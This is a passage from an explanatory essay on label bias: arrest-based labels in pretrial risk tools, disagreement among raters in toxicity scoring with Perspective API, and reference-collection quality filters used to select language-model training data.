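| Aggravated assault | 596,324 | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 2,669,399 | 57% | 43% |

Police arrested a larger share of White offenders for all five crimes, which is the opposite of the pattern for drugs. Much of the gap comes from where the crimes happened. In Memphis, 26% of simple assaults led to an arrest, and 89% of the offenders were Black. In and around Nashville, 54% led to an arrest, and 57% of the offenders were Black. Police arrested Black and White offenders at similar rates within each city, but Memphis accounted for 51% of Tennessee's incidents with a Black offender and only 5% of those with a White one. A person with a 30% chance of committing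 a simple assault known to the police would have a 16% chance of arrest in Nashville and an 8% chance in Memphis, so the invented example above is plausible.

The researchers also fitted a logistic regression for each crime to estimate how the odds of arrest change with one feature of an incident while the others stay the same. The features included injuries, weapons, whether the victim knew the offender, and the size of the police force. White offenders had about 27% higher odds of arrest in robberies, but only 3% higher odds in aggravated assaults and 4% higher odds in simple assaults. The difference was not statistically significant for rape or murder.

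Even the direction of the disparity changed with the kind of incident. When Fogliato and colleagues re-estimated the models on samples weighted toward particular circumstances, White offenders were generally more likely than Black offenders to be arrested if the victim was White, but appeared less likely to be arrested for rape and simple assault if the victim was Black. A developer therefore can't correct the labels with a single adjustment for race.

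Fogliato and colleagues suggest that police may put less effort into crimes with Black victims, and that people in heavily policed Black neighborhoods may not trust the police enough to cooperate. Some of the variation in arrest rates may come from how agencies report crimes, since an agency that reports only the crimes it solves will appear to have a very high arrest rate. If the rates are roughly right, though, a tool trained on rearrests will underestimate the risk of assault in a city like Memphis. It will also underestimate the risk from sex offenders compared with people who commit aggravated assault, because so few reported rapes lead to an arrest.

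### When more information makes a score worse

*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) shows that adding information such as a person's neighborhood to correct for policing can make the tool worse.

Suppose two people have two past arrests each. The first lives where police make an arrest for half of all offenses, and the second lives where they make one for a quarter. On average, two arrests reflect four offenses in the first area and eight in the second, so the second person has probably offended more. But future arrests are also more likely in the first area, so a tool trained on arrests will learn to add risk for living there, even though knowing the neighborhood should lower the estimate of the first person's offending.

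Let Y be offending, Y′ arrest, X the inputs a model already has and Z an extra input. Suppose that, among people with the same X, Z is positively correlated with either Y or Y′ and negatively correlated with the other. Then a model trained on Y′ predicts Y with a smaller average squared error if it leaves Z out. This version of the result assumes that the prediction is linear in Z. If arrests differed from offenses only by random noise unrelated to X and Z, extra information would generally help, as developers usually assume.

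The researchers illustrate this with a simulated population. Z is the level of policing in a person's neighborhood, B₀ and B₁ are the person's criminal behavior at an earlier and a later time, and A₀ and A₁ are arrests at the same times:

B₀ = βZ + noise

A₀ = αZ + γB₀ + noise

The equations for B₁ and A₁ have the same form. In the appendix to a 2023 version of the paper, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues scale every variable to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. They set α and γ to 0.4, and also the covariance between the noise in earlier and later behavior. If neighborhood has no effect on behavior, so that β = 0, the equations imply these average squared errors for models trained to predict later arrests:

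| Inputs | Error in predicting later arrests | Error in predicting later behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Past arrests | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Past arrests and neighborhood | 0.84 | 1.14 |

Adding neighborhood makes the model better at predicting arrests, but its predictions of behavior become less accurate than predicting the average for everybody, which would give an error of 1.00.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues then turned to 25,918 felony arrests in a large American county between 2013 and 2019. They trained two models on real rearrests. The smaller model used age and the number of past arrests, and the larger one also used whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed district. Nobody knows who in the county really reoffended, so the researchers simulated it, giving each person a probability of offending of

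1/(1 + e^(−s)), where s = −1 − age/100 + (past arrests)/2 + ρZ.

Here Z is 1 for a heavily policed district and 0 for any other. For a 30-year-old with two past arrests, the probability is 43% outside a heavily policed district. Inside one, it is 31% if ρ is −0.5 and 55% if ρ is 0.5. The smaller model was better at ranking offenders above non-offenders when ρ was negative, and the larger model was better when ρ was positive enough. The county can't use this exercise to choose between the models, because no record contains ρ. A developer can only try a range of plausible values.

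The researchers were able to run a firmer test in medicine, using a synthetic version of the data from the 2019 hospital study, which includes later illness as well as cost. They trained two models to predict cost. One used 128 inputs describing current health, and the other added past costs and demographic details, for a total of 150. At every program size, the smaller model found more of the patients who had at least three chronic conditions the following year, and it selected more Black patients.

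The PSA does not use a defendant's address or neighborhood, which seems sensible given this argument. But it does use pending charges and convictions, which depend partly on where the police were looking.

### The case for arrest records

Defenders of arrest labels can concede most of this for drug crimes and still defend the labels for violent ones. Police have less discretion after a serious assault than after finding a bag of drugs, and the case often starts with a victim's complaint. A court that ignored such arrests would be ignoring that complaint. There is also some evidence that arrests for violence are not mainly a record of police prejudice. In national surveys that ask people about crimes they have suffered, reported or not, the racial makeup of the offenders roughly matches that of the people police arrest.

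Researchers can instead ask people about their own crimes, but respondents may lie or forget, and most such data come from young people in particular places. Fogliato and colleagues mention a long-running study of adolescents in Philadelphia and in Maricopa County, Arizona, and warn against applying the results to older offenders or other regions without careful thought.

These are good reasons to prefer violent arrests to drug arrests as a label, but they don't show that violent arrests are an accurate record of violence. The survey comparison uses national averages, which can match even if arrests overstate offending in one city and understate it in another. Serious crimes don't always lead to arrests, as the figures for rape show. Victims in the 2019 national survey had reported only about two in five violent incidents to the police. A label based on arrests also leaves out every victim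 whose attacker the police never caught, which is a problem for the argument from victims.

### Recent validations

A validation study compares a tool's scores with what happened to the people who received them. A common summary is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen person with a new arrest has a higher score than a randomly chosen person without one. Random guessing gives 0.5. Severson and Ferguson's *A Revalidation Study of Bernalillo County's Public Safety Assessment* examined 22,387 felony cases in the New Mexico county and found AUCs between 0.58 and 0.69 for the PSA's predictions. The PSA's violence flag performed poorly for Black defendants.

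Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg (2025), in *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment*, extended the work to 10,872 felony cases in two other districts of the state. The share of defendants without a new arrest or charge, which the researchers call the "public safety rate", fell from 92% in the lowest-risk category to about 60% in the highest, so the score does help predict arrests. They recommend that New Mexico keep using the PSA, although it again predicted violence less well. They could not compare racial groups, because 64.6% of the cases had no data on race or ethnicity.

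Results were weaker in South Dakota. Policy Research's *Public Safety Assessment in Pennington County* (2025) examined 4,570 cases from 2018 to 2021 and rated the PSA's validity as fair for new arrests and poor for missed court dates. Both scores worked better for white people than for Native Americans.

Multnomah County in Oregon, which adopted the PSA in June 2023, limits how judges use the scores. Officials wrote their own list of violent offenses to test the violence flag, but do not show the flag to judges. Lovins and Magnuson explain that places using the PSA have consistently found the flag unreliable and too quick to label people as dangerous. Judges in the county use the other two scores only to decide how closely to monitor a person after release, from no contact to a weekly phone call and perhaps a monthly visit. A mistaken label does much less damage there than in a court that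 uses the score to decide who stays in jail.

These studies all measured danger by arrests or charges, so they could not have detected the problem in the worked example. A California law, SB 36, sets a stricter standard on paper. It requires validation of pretrial tools, defined as measuring how accurately they assess the risk from "the commission of a new criminal offense" (quoted in Sonoma County, 2023). But counties can measure new offenses only through records of arrests, charges and convictions.

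### Disagreement about public safety

Using rearrest to measure danger is partly a proxy error, because a defendant and a prosecutor with a perfect record of every offense would have no reason to argue about arrest rates in Memphis. But they could still disagree about which offenses make the public less safe. Someone who has given evidence against a neighbor may regard a threat as violence, and a defense lawyer may reply that nobody was hurt. The PSA's main score doesn't reflect this disagreement because it counts every offense that can carry jail the same way, though few people on either side would say that a traffic offense and a stabbing are equally dangerous.

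People might also disagree about whose safety counts. According to Lovins and Magnuson, officials in Multnomah County have long been concerned about pretrial detention harming residents and the community. Rearrest during pretrial release cannot measure that harm. A defendant jailed before trial cannot be rearrested in the community, and the measure does not change if they lose a job or another prisoner attacks them.

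## Toxic language decided by majority vote

Apart from the comment itself, the only evidence about whether a comment is toxic is how people react to it, so developers ask raters. By contrast, a hospital can compare a cost score with blood tests, and a court can at least imagine comparing a risk score with a complete list of offenses. Since 2017 the standard product of the rating method has been Perspective API, a free service from Jigsaw, a subsidiary of Google. Websites send it comments, and it returns a toxicity score between 0 and 1 for each one.

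### From ratings to a score

*The fabrics of machine moderation* (Rieder and Skop, 2021) traces the project to a meeting between its developers and women targeted by the Gamergate harassment campaign. The developers concluded that abuse drives people out of public discussion, and cited a survey in which 27% of American internet users had held back a post after seeing someone harassed. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* reflects this concern by defining a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and also "likely to make someone leave a discussion."

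Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, object that toxic comments often keep people in a discussion. In one experiment, people spent less time on social media after researchers removed toxic content from their feeds, and on Twitter toxic conversations tend to attract more replies than civil ones. These findings are compatible with the definition, because an insult can drive away its target while attracting other people. It therefore matters whose departure counts, which the word "someone" doesn't specify.

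Jigsaw never documented who rated the comments that Perspective learned from, but a dataset it released to other developers shows the general method. According to VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI*, almost 9,000 people rated the comments, usually 3 to 10 people for each. Developers could train a model on these ratings to predict the probability that a person would find a comment toxic. If seven out of ten raters find a comment toxic, the model should learn to give it a score of 0.7.

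However, Hartmann and colleagues point out that the published definition requires a comment to be both rude and likely to make someone leave the discussion, while the rating scheme let raters call it toxic for either reason alone. For example, six of ten raters might find a sarcastic reply rude, and two of those six might also think it would make someone leave. A seventh might find it polite but so condescending that people would give up on the discussion. Two of the ten would then consider the reply toxic under the published definition, compared with seven under the rating scheme.

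A website still has to turn the score into a decision. If the score were simply the share of raters who object, a threshold of one half would amount to a majority vote. But Jigsaw adjusted the scores to a test collection in which half the comments were toxic, which no real forum resembles. Suppose the scores are exactly right for that collection, so that 70% of the comments scoring 0.7 are toxic. On a forum where only 5% of comments are toxic, the probability for a comment with the same score is

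(0.7 × 0.05) / (0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.95),

or about 11%. Researchers often used 0.7 as their threshold anyway, and many did not report which threshold they had used.

### Ten years of borrowed scores

At its peak, Perspective handled 500 million requests a day, and publishers such as the New York Times built it into their comment systems. It also became a standard research tool. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that use or study it. In 83 of them, researchers tested Perspective itself, usually as a baseline for other classifiers. In 50, social scientists used its scores to measure online discussion. In 29, developers of language models used it to remove toxic text from training data, and in 61 they used it to grade the output of finished models. The remaining 18 papers are critiques.

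Many of these researchers wanted to measure something other than toxicity, such as hate speech, which attacks people for belonging to a group, or incivility in politics. Hartmann and colleagues cite a test of Perspective on tweets by members of Congress, in which human coders had marked the uncivil ones. The test used the F1 score, which is high only if a classifier finds most of the right cases and flags few wrong ones. A perfect score is 1, and Perspective reached at most 0.33 at any threshold. This result is little evidence of how well Perspective measured toxicity, but it is a serious problem for papers that used Perspective's scores to measure incivility.

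Jigsaw also retrained Perspective without numbering the versions, so the same comment could get different scores in different years. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023) rescored old texts to show the effect on published work. Results only a few months old had already changed dramatically, with no announcement. In RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of text openings for testing language models, about 10,000 openings went from toxic to not toxic and 232 went the other way, so the number of toxic openings fell by 49%. Rescoring also changed how a leading benchmark ranked its 37 language models.

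Perspective's errors were hard for outsiders to explain. In Jigsaw's early tests, it scored "I am a gay man" as toxic. Researchers later found that it gave an abusive Hindi word a toxicity score of 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97. According to *Toxic Bias* (2023), it rated German text as more toxic than comparable text in other languages. It also flagged African American English too often. Because Jigsaw kept no public record of the raters or their instructions, nobody outside the company can tell whether this last error came from the choice of raters, their instructions or the comments they were shown.

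The damage could add up when developers used Perspective twice. If a developer removes everything Perspective flags from the training text, the language model will be trained on less African American English and will probably write it less well. If the developer then uses Perspective to grade the model's output, the missing dialect can only improve the grade. The results would show low toxicity and no sign that anything had gone wrong.

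Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that Perspective's faults are well known partly because Jigsaw published so much about it, including its own bias tests. Competitors may be worse, but no one can check. Perspective also outperformed academic classifiers at detecting hate speech in realistic conditions, although all of them did badly.

Jigsaw will switch Perspective off on December 31, 2026. In its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Jigsaw gives lower demand for a standalone tool of this kind as a reason, and offers no direct help with moving to another one. After that date, nobody will be able to check an old score or produce a new one. Hartmann and colleagues have saved Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, so later researchers will have a fixed point of comparison. Perspective's definition will partly survive because Detoxify, the most used open alternative,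 was trained on data that Jigsaw released. Newer tools such as Llama Guard are grader models, so whoever writes the prompt decides their definition.

### Raters' attitudes

Perspective would probably have learned different scores from different raters. The classic evidence comes from *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), in which Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues asked 641 Americans to rate 15 posts for offensiveness and racism. Five posts were anti-Black, such as "Where is white history month?" Five contained swear words. The other five were in African American English, a group of dialects common among Black Americans, and contained neither swearing nor prejudice. The raters also answered questions about their politics and attitudes.

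People who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs rated the anti-Black posts as less racist (r = −0.57), and so did conservatives (r = −0.44). Here r is the correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relationship. Squaring it shows that, taken separately, the scale accounts for about a third of the variation between raters and politics for about a fifth. The raters' own race mattered much less. Black raters found the anti-Black posts slightly more offensive than White raters did (3.85 against 3.59 out of 5), but the two groups did not differ significantly in how racist they found them.

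Sap and colleagues had expected White raters to find the posts in African American English more offensive, but Black and White raters did not differ significantly on those posts either. Only about 80 of the raters were Black, so the study could have missed a small difference. Still, the result gives little reason to think that hiring more Black raters would by itself stop a classifier from flagging the dialect. In a second study, with 173 raters and 571 posts, conservatives rated posts in African American English as somewhat more offensive and more racist than liberals did.

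The correlation of −0.57 depends on a disputed definition of racist beliefs. The scale used to measure them comes from the Modern Racism Scale, which John McConahay published in 1986. People score higher if they agree that "discrimination against racial minorities is no longer a problem in the United States", or that minorities have become too demanding about equal rights. Researchers have long disagreed about scales of this kind. Critics include Paul Sniderman and Philip Tetlock, and defenders include David Sears and Donald Kinder. One objection is that people with no hostility to Black people may believe discrimination has ended because they are badly informed, or may oppose further government action on principle. In this sample, scores on the scale had a correlation of 0.70 with being conservative, so some of what the scale measures may simply be politics.

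In the scale's defense, two of its five items are about minorities getting more money or respect "than they deserve", which sounds more like resentment than like a theory of government. The published correlations also allow a rough check. If x is the scale, y the racism rating and z conservatism, the correlation between x and y among people with the same politics is roughly

(r_xy − r_xz × r_yz) / √((1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²)).

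With the study's figures, this comes to −0.41. The same calculation for politics, among people with the same score on the scale, gives only −0.06. So the scale seems to capture something relevant that the study's measure of politics does not. But two psychologists could look at the same completed questionnaire and disagree about whether "racist beliefs" is the right name for it, just as two raters can disagree about the post.

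Sap and colleagues also compared the ratings in their second study with Perspective's scores. For anti-Black posts, the scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of people high on the scale and at 0.17 with those of people low on it. The researchers suggest that Perspective underestimates anti-Black content in a similar way to people high on the scale. The evidence is thin because both correlations are weak, the difference between them could be due to chance (P = 0.056), and the researchers call the comparison a pilot study. Part of the difference may come from people low on the scale giving nearly every anti-Black post a high rating, which leaves less variation for any score to match.

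### Disagreement inside a group

Outsiders can misjudge a community's language, so Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, asked community members about reclaimed slurs. These are insults that some members of the insulted group now use among themselves with affection or pride. The researchers chose 100 posts for each of three slurs, aimed at Black people, gay people and women. Members of each community said, among other things, whether a post was derogatory and whether a moderation system should report it as hate speech.

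The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for the agreement that would arise by chance. The formula is

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance).

Alpha is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when their ratings match no better than random ones. Suppose two raters read 100 posts and each flags five as hate speech, but their flags overlap on only one post. They disagree about eight posts, so they agree on 92%. But since only 5% of their labels are "hate speech", two labels drawn at random would differ 9.5% of the time (2 × 0.05 × 0.95). Alpha is 1 − 8/9.5, or about 0.16. If half of the labels had been "hate speech", the same 92% agreement would have given an alpha of 0.84.

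In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*, Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026) had crowdworkers label posts about the 2024 American election. Pairs of raters agreed about hate speech 91% of the time, but alpha was only 0.18. The percentage was high mostly because so many posts were obviously not hate speech.

Chance and colleagues cite 0.80 as a high value for alpha. Averaged over their seven questions, alpha was 0.21 for the slur against women, 0.15 for the slur against gay people and 0.06 for the slur against Black people. The raters agreed most about whether a post was derogatory, but alpha for that question never exceeded 0.33.

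A few of these low alphas may have the same cause as in the election data. When the raters had to imagine that the author was not Black, alpha for reporting posts with the n-word was −0.06. A handful of dissenting answers can produce that figure if nearly everyone would report nearly every such post. Other disagreements were about what a post meant. One rater thought that a tweet about wanting "a lemonade moment" referred to Beyoncé, and another thought it was nonsense, though the two may well have shared the same values. Raters saw the posts without the author's profile or the rest of the conversation, so the study probably overstates how divided community members would be about slurs if they knew who was talking to whom.

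The sample is also tiny, with 21 people completing the task and six to nine for each slur. The researchers recruited them through organizations for Black people, queer people and women who work in AI, and do not claim that the results generalize. Even so, the volunteers did not agree more than the wider community, as such a narrow group might have been expected to.

The researchers then compared the share of raters who would report each post with Perspective's score for attacks on identity. For the n-word, the average gap was 0.42 when the raters imagined a Black author and 0.14 when they imagined an author who was not Black. Perspective sees only the text, so it has to give both authors the same score, and for this word its score fitted the outsider much better. For the slur against women the pattern was slightly reversed, with gaps of 0.18 and 0.22. (These comparisons treat the score as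 a probability, which Jigsaw's adjustment makes doubtful.)

Google and Jigsaw had already tried recruiting raters by identity. In *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022), Goyal, Rosen and colleagues formed one pool of African American raters, one of LGBTQ raters and one of people who were neither, and had all three rate the same comments. The pools' ratings differed significantly on comments about those identities. But the recruiting firm had first given candidates a test on toxicity and kept only those who matched the researchers' answers at least 75% of the time. The test sensibly left out ambiguous examples about the groups in the study, but it could still have excluded people whose general idea of toxicity differed from the researchers'.

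Different identities and experiences also affect toxicity ratings differently. In the survey behind *Designing toxic content classification for a diversity of perspectives*, the odds of calling a comment toxic were 1.64 times as high for people who identified as LGBTQ+ as for those who did not, other things being equal. The odds were 0.78 times as high for people who regularly saw others targeted by toxic comments as for those who did not, perhaps because people get used to such comments. The researchers concluded that no single demographic variable or experience determines how people interpret them.

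The election study likewise found mostly small effects, measured by Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one. The largest value was 0.27, between raters' ideology and labeling a post as speculation. The value was 0.17 for ideology and hate speech, and 0.06 for ideology and conspiracy theories. Raters further to the right were a little more likely to call a post hate speech. This doesn't necessarily contradict Sap and colleagues, because the election study's instructions defined hate speech to include false statements that damage a person's reputation, so an attack on a politician could count.

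The election study had only 34 raters, three of them Republicans, so it provides little evidence about Republicans in general. Each person labeled about 88 posts, so one strict Republican could shift the party's figure. The small effects are better evidence that most of the disagreement is between individuals than of how far the parties differ.

### Soft labels and one output per rater

Several proposed fixes keep raters' disagreement in the data instead of recording only the majority's answer. The simplest is the soft label, which records the share of raters who chose each answer. If two of three raters call a post hate speech and the third calls it offensive, the majority label is "hate speech", while the soft label is 0.67 for hate speech and 0.33 for offensive. Training then adjusts the classifier to match these proportions.

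A soft label shows what share of raters dissented but not who they were. In the invented example from the first section, where seven raters from group A accepted a joke and three from group B objected, the soft label for "toxic" is 0.3. This helps a moderator see that the joke is disputed, but a platform that hides comments above 0.5 will leave it up, as it would after a majority vote. If seven raters came from group B and three from group A, the label would be 0.7 and the platform would hide the joke.

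A more elaborate fix gives the classifier a separate output for each rater. A shared part of the model turns the text into a list of numbers, and a small part for each rater turns those numbers into a prediction of that rater's label. Each training label adjusts the shared part and the part for the rater who gave it. After training, the developer can use the model to predict how any of these raters would judge a post they haven't seen.

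Muhumuza and colleagues tested both repairs on HateXplain, the dataset whose raters disagreed about nearly half of the posts. In 42.6% of the disputed posts in the test set, every rater found the post harmful, and they disagreed only about whether to call it "hate speech" or "offensive". The version with separate outputs covered 106 raters and averaged its predictions for them to classify each post.

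| Training method | Accuracy on agreed posts | Accuracy on disputed posts | Predictions on disputed posts that match a dissenting rater | Average confidence when wrong about hate speech versus offensive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 80.1% | 57.9% | 29.1% | 0.71 |
| Soft labels | 80.2% | 57.7% | 30.8% | 0.65 |
| One output per rater | 82.6% | 54.5% | 30.7% | 0.50 |

Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that neither repair restores accuracy on disputed posts, and that developers should instead change how they collect labels. They suggest replacing the distinction between "offensive" and "hate speech" with a graded scale of harm, and recruiting more raters from the communities the posts are about. They add that developers would have to pay these raters properly and support them, since they would be reading abuse aimed at people like themselves.

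The accuracy figures are weaker evidence against the repairs than they seem, because accuracy on disputed posts still means agreement with the majority label. A classifier that always predicted the dissenting rater's label would score zero. When three raters split two to one, one picked at random agrees with the majority label only two thirds of the time, so 58% is not far below a human rater's expected score.

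Averaging all 106 outputs also reintroduces the majority vote at the last step, as Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge. Even if the model had learned every dissenter's views perfectly, the average would hide them. A fairer test of separate outputs would compare each one with its own rater's labels for new posts. The experiment does show that both repairs make the classifier less confident when it disagrees with the majority. A platform could use that uncertainty to send disputed posts to a person.

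### Juries

Jury learning, which Mitchell Gordon and colleagues proposed in 2022, also trains a model to predict individual raters' judgments, but the developer then decides how much weight each group of raters gets in the verdict, as if choosing a jury. HateXplain contains no information about who its raters were, so Muhumuza and colleagues could not test this method on it.

Suppose that, for another joke about a religious custom, the model predicts that a rater from group A has a 10% chance of calling it toxic and a rater from group B a 70% chance. The joke counts as toxic if the expected number of toxic votes on the ten-seat jury is above five. With seven seats for A and three for B, the expected number is 7 × 0.1 + 3 × 0.7, or 2.8, so the joke does not count as toxic.

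| Seats for group A | Seats for group B | Expected toxic votes | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3 | 2.8 | not toxic |
| 5 | 5 | 4.0 | not toxic |
| 3 | 7 | 5.2 | toxic |
| 0 | 10 | 7.0 | toxic |

Only the seats change from row to row; the text and the predictions stay the same. Equal seats are not enough for group B to prevail here, because group A is nearly unanimous and B is more divided. The developer can't determine from data which row to use, but the choice is at least written down, so other people can dispute it. A developer who hires whichever crowdworkers are available also picks a row, usually without knowing which one.

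Gupta, De-Arteaga and Lease (2026), in *A Scalable MTL Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements in Annotation Tasks*, published in November, let the seats depend on whom a comment is about. Their model predicts how a rater from group a would judge a comment about group t. The developer then sets a weight π(a, t) for each group of raters, with the weights for every t adding up to 1, and the score is

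Σ π(a, t) × (predicted chance that a rater from group a objects to the comment about group t),

where Σ means adding up over all groups of raters. In their experiments the targeted group had a weight of 1 and everyone else had 0, so Black raters alone decided about posts targeting Black people, and White raters alone about posts targeting White people.

On a large collection of rated posts, this model had an average F1 score of 0.65. A model given only whom the post targeted scored 0.49, and an earlier method that added the rater's group to the text scored 0.55. The share of toxic posts the new model caught also varied less between groups. The gap between the highest and lowest groups was 17 percentage points, compared with 29 for the model given only the target. When software inferred whom a post targeted, the new model's F1 score fell to 0.59, but it still outscored the other two.

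These are gains in predicting what targeted groups think. But the test counted the targeted group's ratings as the correct answers, so the results can't justify giving that group all the seats. Gupta and colleagues defend that choice separately, arguing that members of a targeted group often have more experience of the harm and more at stake. Someone who thinks a platform's rules should reflect all of its users could accept all of the paper's results and still choose equal weights.

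Giving seats to groups is useful only if a person's group helps predict their judgment. *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) tested when it does. The study used three collections of texts, one of them chatbot conversations, and gave language models either the text alone or the text plus a demographic profile of the rater. The profile hardly helped predict one person's answer. It raised the F1 score from 0.41 to 0.43 at best for models that only received instructions, and slightly lowered the score for models trained for the task.

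The profiles were more useful for predicting averages. In trained models, the average squared error in predicting the share of all raters who would object fell from 0.120 to 0.075. Some of that improvement may come simply from profiles spreading the answers out, since a model given only the text tends to give the same answer for every rater, which pushes its average toward 0 or 1. But the errors for specific groups also fell, from 0.198 to about 0.180.

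The researchers explain the contrast by treating each judgment as the sum of the general reaction to the text, a shift that depends on the rater's demographics, and a personal remainder. Averaging over many people largely cancels the remainders, because the variance of their average is inversely proportional to the number of raters, but the demographic shift stays. If belonging to a group raises the chance of objecting from 50% to 60%, that shift of 0.1 is hard to see in a single yes-or-no answer, which has a standard deviation of about 0.5. It is easier to see in the average of 81 answers, which has a standard deviation of about 0.055.

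The remainder is by far the largest part of the disagreement within each text. No single demographic characteristic accounted for more than 6.2% of it in any of the three collections. Raters from the same demographic group agreed with each other at most 3.1 percentage points more often than raters from different groups did. A platform can therefore forecast reasonably well how often group B would object to a joke, but it can't assume that any one member's view represents the rest. In the jury example, even a jury drawn entirely from group B would be expected to overrule three of its ten members.

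## Good writing defined by a reference collection

Perspective's raters answered a written question about each comment. Developers who select text for training a language model often rely on a reference collection, a set of texts they regard as good, instead of writing such a question.

### From the web to a training set

A language model learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or piece of a word, in a large amount of text. Most of that text comes from the web, often through Common Crawl, a public archive that has collected pages since 2007. Much of the archive is useless for training because it consists of menus, keyword lists, gibberish and duplicate pages. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) note in *The FineWeb Datasets* that training on such text can make a model worse, but removing too much leaves too little to learn from. Simple rules catch some of the junk. One of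 the FineWeb rules drops a page if 12% or fewer of its lines end with a punctuation mark.

To choose among web pages that people wrote for other people to read, many developers use a quality classifier, trained with a reference collection as positive examples and random web pages as negative ones. They keep the pages that score above a threshold, or the top few percent. For GPT-3, released in 2020, OpenAI's positive examples were Wikipedia, books, and web pages that had done well on the discussion site Reddit. Meta's first LLaMA model used pages that Wikipedia articles cite. The training labels record only where each text came from, and nobody judges whether an individual page is good or bad. For GPT-3, the collection itself served as the definition of quality. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) point out in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* that OpenAI called its sources high-quality,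 with Wikipedia as an example, but never explained what that meant.

The random pages are part of the definition too. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, show that with equal numbers of both kinds of example, an ideal classifier gives a page x the score

s(x) = p_ref(x) / (p_ref(x) + p_web(x)),

where p_ref and p_web are how common such a page is in the reference collection and on the web. Suppose film reviews make up 2% of the collection and 1% of the web, and opera reviews make up 0.1% and 0.01%. Film reviews score 0.67 and opera reviews 0.91. A developer with a threshold of 0.8 will keep the opera reviews and lose the film reviews, even though the collection contains twenty times as many film reviews.

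### School newspapers, false news and poetry

Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt GPT-3's filter from OpenAI's description. They trained it to distinguish 80 million words each of Wikipedia, books and an open copy of the Reddit-linked pages from 240 million words of Common Crawl. They then used it to score 910,000 articles from the websites of 1,410 American high school newspapers. The articles are all roughly the same kind of writing, and each school can be linked to census data by its ZIP code.

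Articles scored higher if they came from larger schools, or from places that were more urban, wealthier or better educated. In a regression on 968 schools, each of these factors had a modest effect. A school in an entirely urban county scored 6.9 percentage points higher than one in an entirely rural county, other things being equal, and each doubling of local home values added 1 point. But the effects add up, and the regression implies a gap of about 12 points between a city school where 60% of adults have degrees and the typical home costs $800,000, and a rural school of the same size and type where the figures are 20% and $100,000. All the factors together explain only 14% of the variation between schools.

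Subject matter had larger effects. Among opinion pieces, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food, and sports pieces scored 25 points higher than food pieces. Pieces that used "I" or "you" scored 5 points lower. The regression on schools did not control for subject, so the gap between city and country schools may partly come from what pupils chose to write about.

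The researchers also compared the scores with other standards of good writing. Articles from factually reliable and unreliable news outlets scored about the same. Pulitzer Prize-winning poetry and plays scored lower than nonfiction, novels and even fan fiction. In essays from an English test for foreign students, the examiners' marks had a correlation of only 0.12 with the filter's scores. The scores depended far more on the essay question. Answers about whether advertisements exaggerate scored 67 points higher than answers to the baseline question.

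These results conflict with the ordinary meaning of "quality", although it would be unfair to expect a classifier that counts short runs of words to detect false news, and OpenAI had not promised that it would. Such a filter also can't replace a safety check. In *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025), a filter trained on the same open copy of the Reddit-linked pages kept 69% of harmful sentences, compared with 55% of all sentences.

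The school study compared scores and could not show which pages OpenAI dropped. OpenAI sampled pages according to their scores instead of using a fixed threshold, so some low-scoring pages got through.

### Home inspectors and sopranos

*AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) directly measured which pages filters remove. The researchers collected 10.3 million websites with an "about" page, on which people describe their work and where they live. They then ran six quality filters and four filters meant to keep only English text on another page from each site. For most of the filters, they simulated removing the lowest-scoring tenth of all pages and, separately, keeping only the highest-scoring tenth. A filter unrelated to occupation would remove about 10% of every occupation's pages in the first case and keep about 10% in the second.

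| Reference collection | Highest removal rates | Highest retention rates |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, books and Reddit-linked pages | home inspectors 33%, realtors 24% | correspondents 38%, game developers 37% |
| Reddit-linked pages | home inspectors 31%, residential specialists 27% | game developers 43%, game designers 39% |
| Pages cited in Wikipedia | quilters 25%, home inspectors 24% | correspondents 32%, mayors 30% |
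| Wikipedia | wedding planners 21%, home inspectors 20% | laureates 35%, sopranos 33% |

The groups a filter favors depend on its reference collection, in ways predictable to anyone familiar with Reddit or Wikipedia. A developer might reasonably want fewer home inspectors' websites, since these are probably advertisements. It is harder to justify filtering out pages by quilters, or by people who describe themselves as "momma", who lost 20% of their pages under the Wikipedia filter.

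More powerful groups scored higher only in some comparisons. Pages by people in less prestigious occupations scored lower, but the relationship was small, and Lucy and colleagues found no significant link between a country's scores and its national income. They had also expected organizations, which can afford editors, to score higher than individuals, but organizations scored lower with every filter.

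Where a page came from mattered most for the language filters. One of them was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe. Some of the removed pages mixed English with Chinese or another language. Others were in English but full of product names and foreign place names, which caused the software to misidentify the language. People with very different ideas of good writing would agree that these were mistakes.

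### Pages fit for a school

Penedo and colleagues, who work at the AI company Hugging Face, used a newer method to build FineWeb-Edu, a widely used public training set. They had Meta's language model Llama 3 score 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. Running such a large model on all 15 trillion tokens of their cleaned web text would cost too much, so they trained a small classifier to copy its scores and ran that instead. They rounded each page's score to a whole number and kept pages that scored 3 or more, which left 1.3 trillion tokens.

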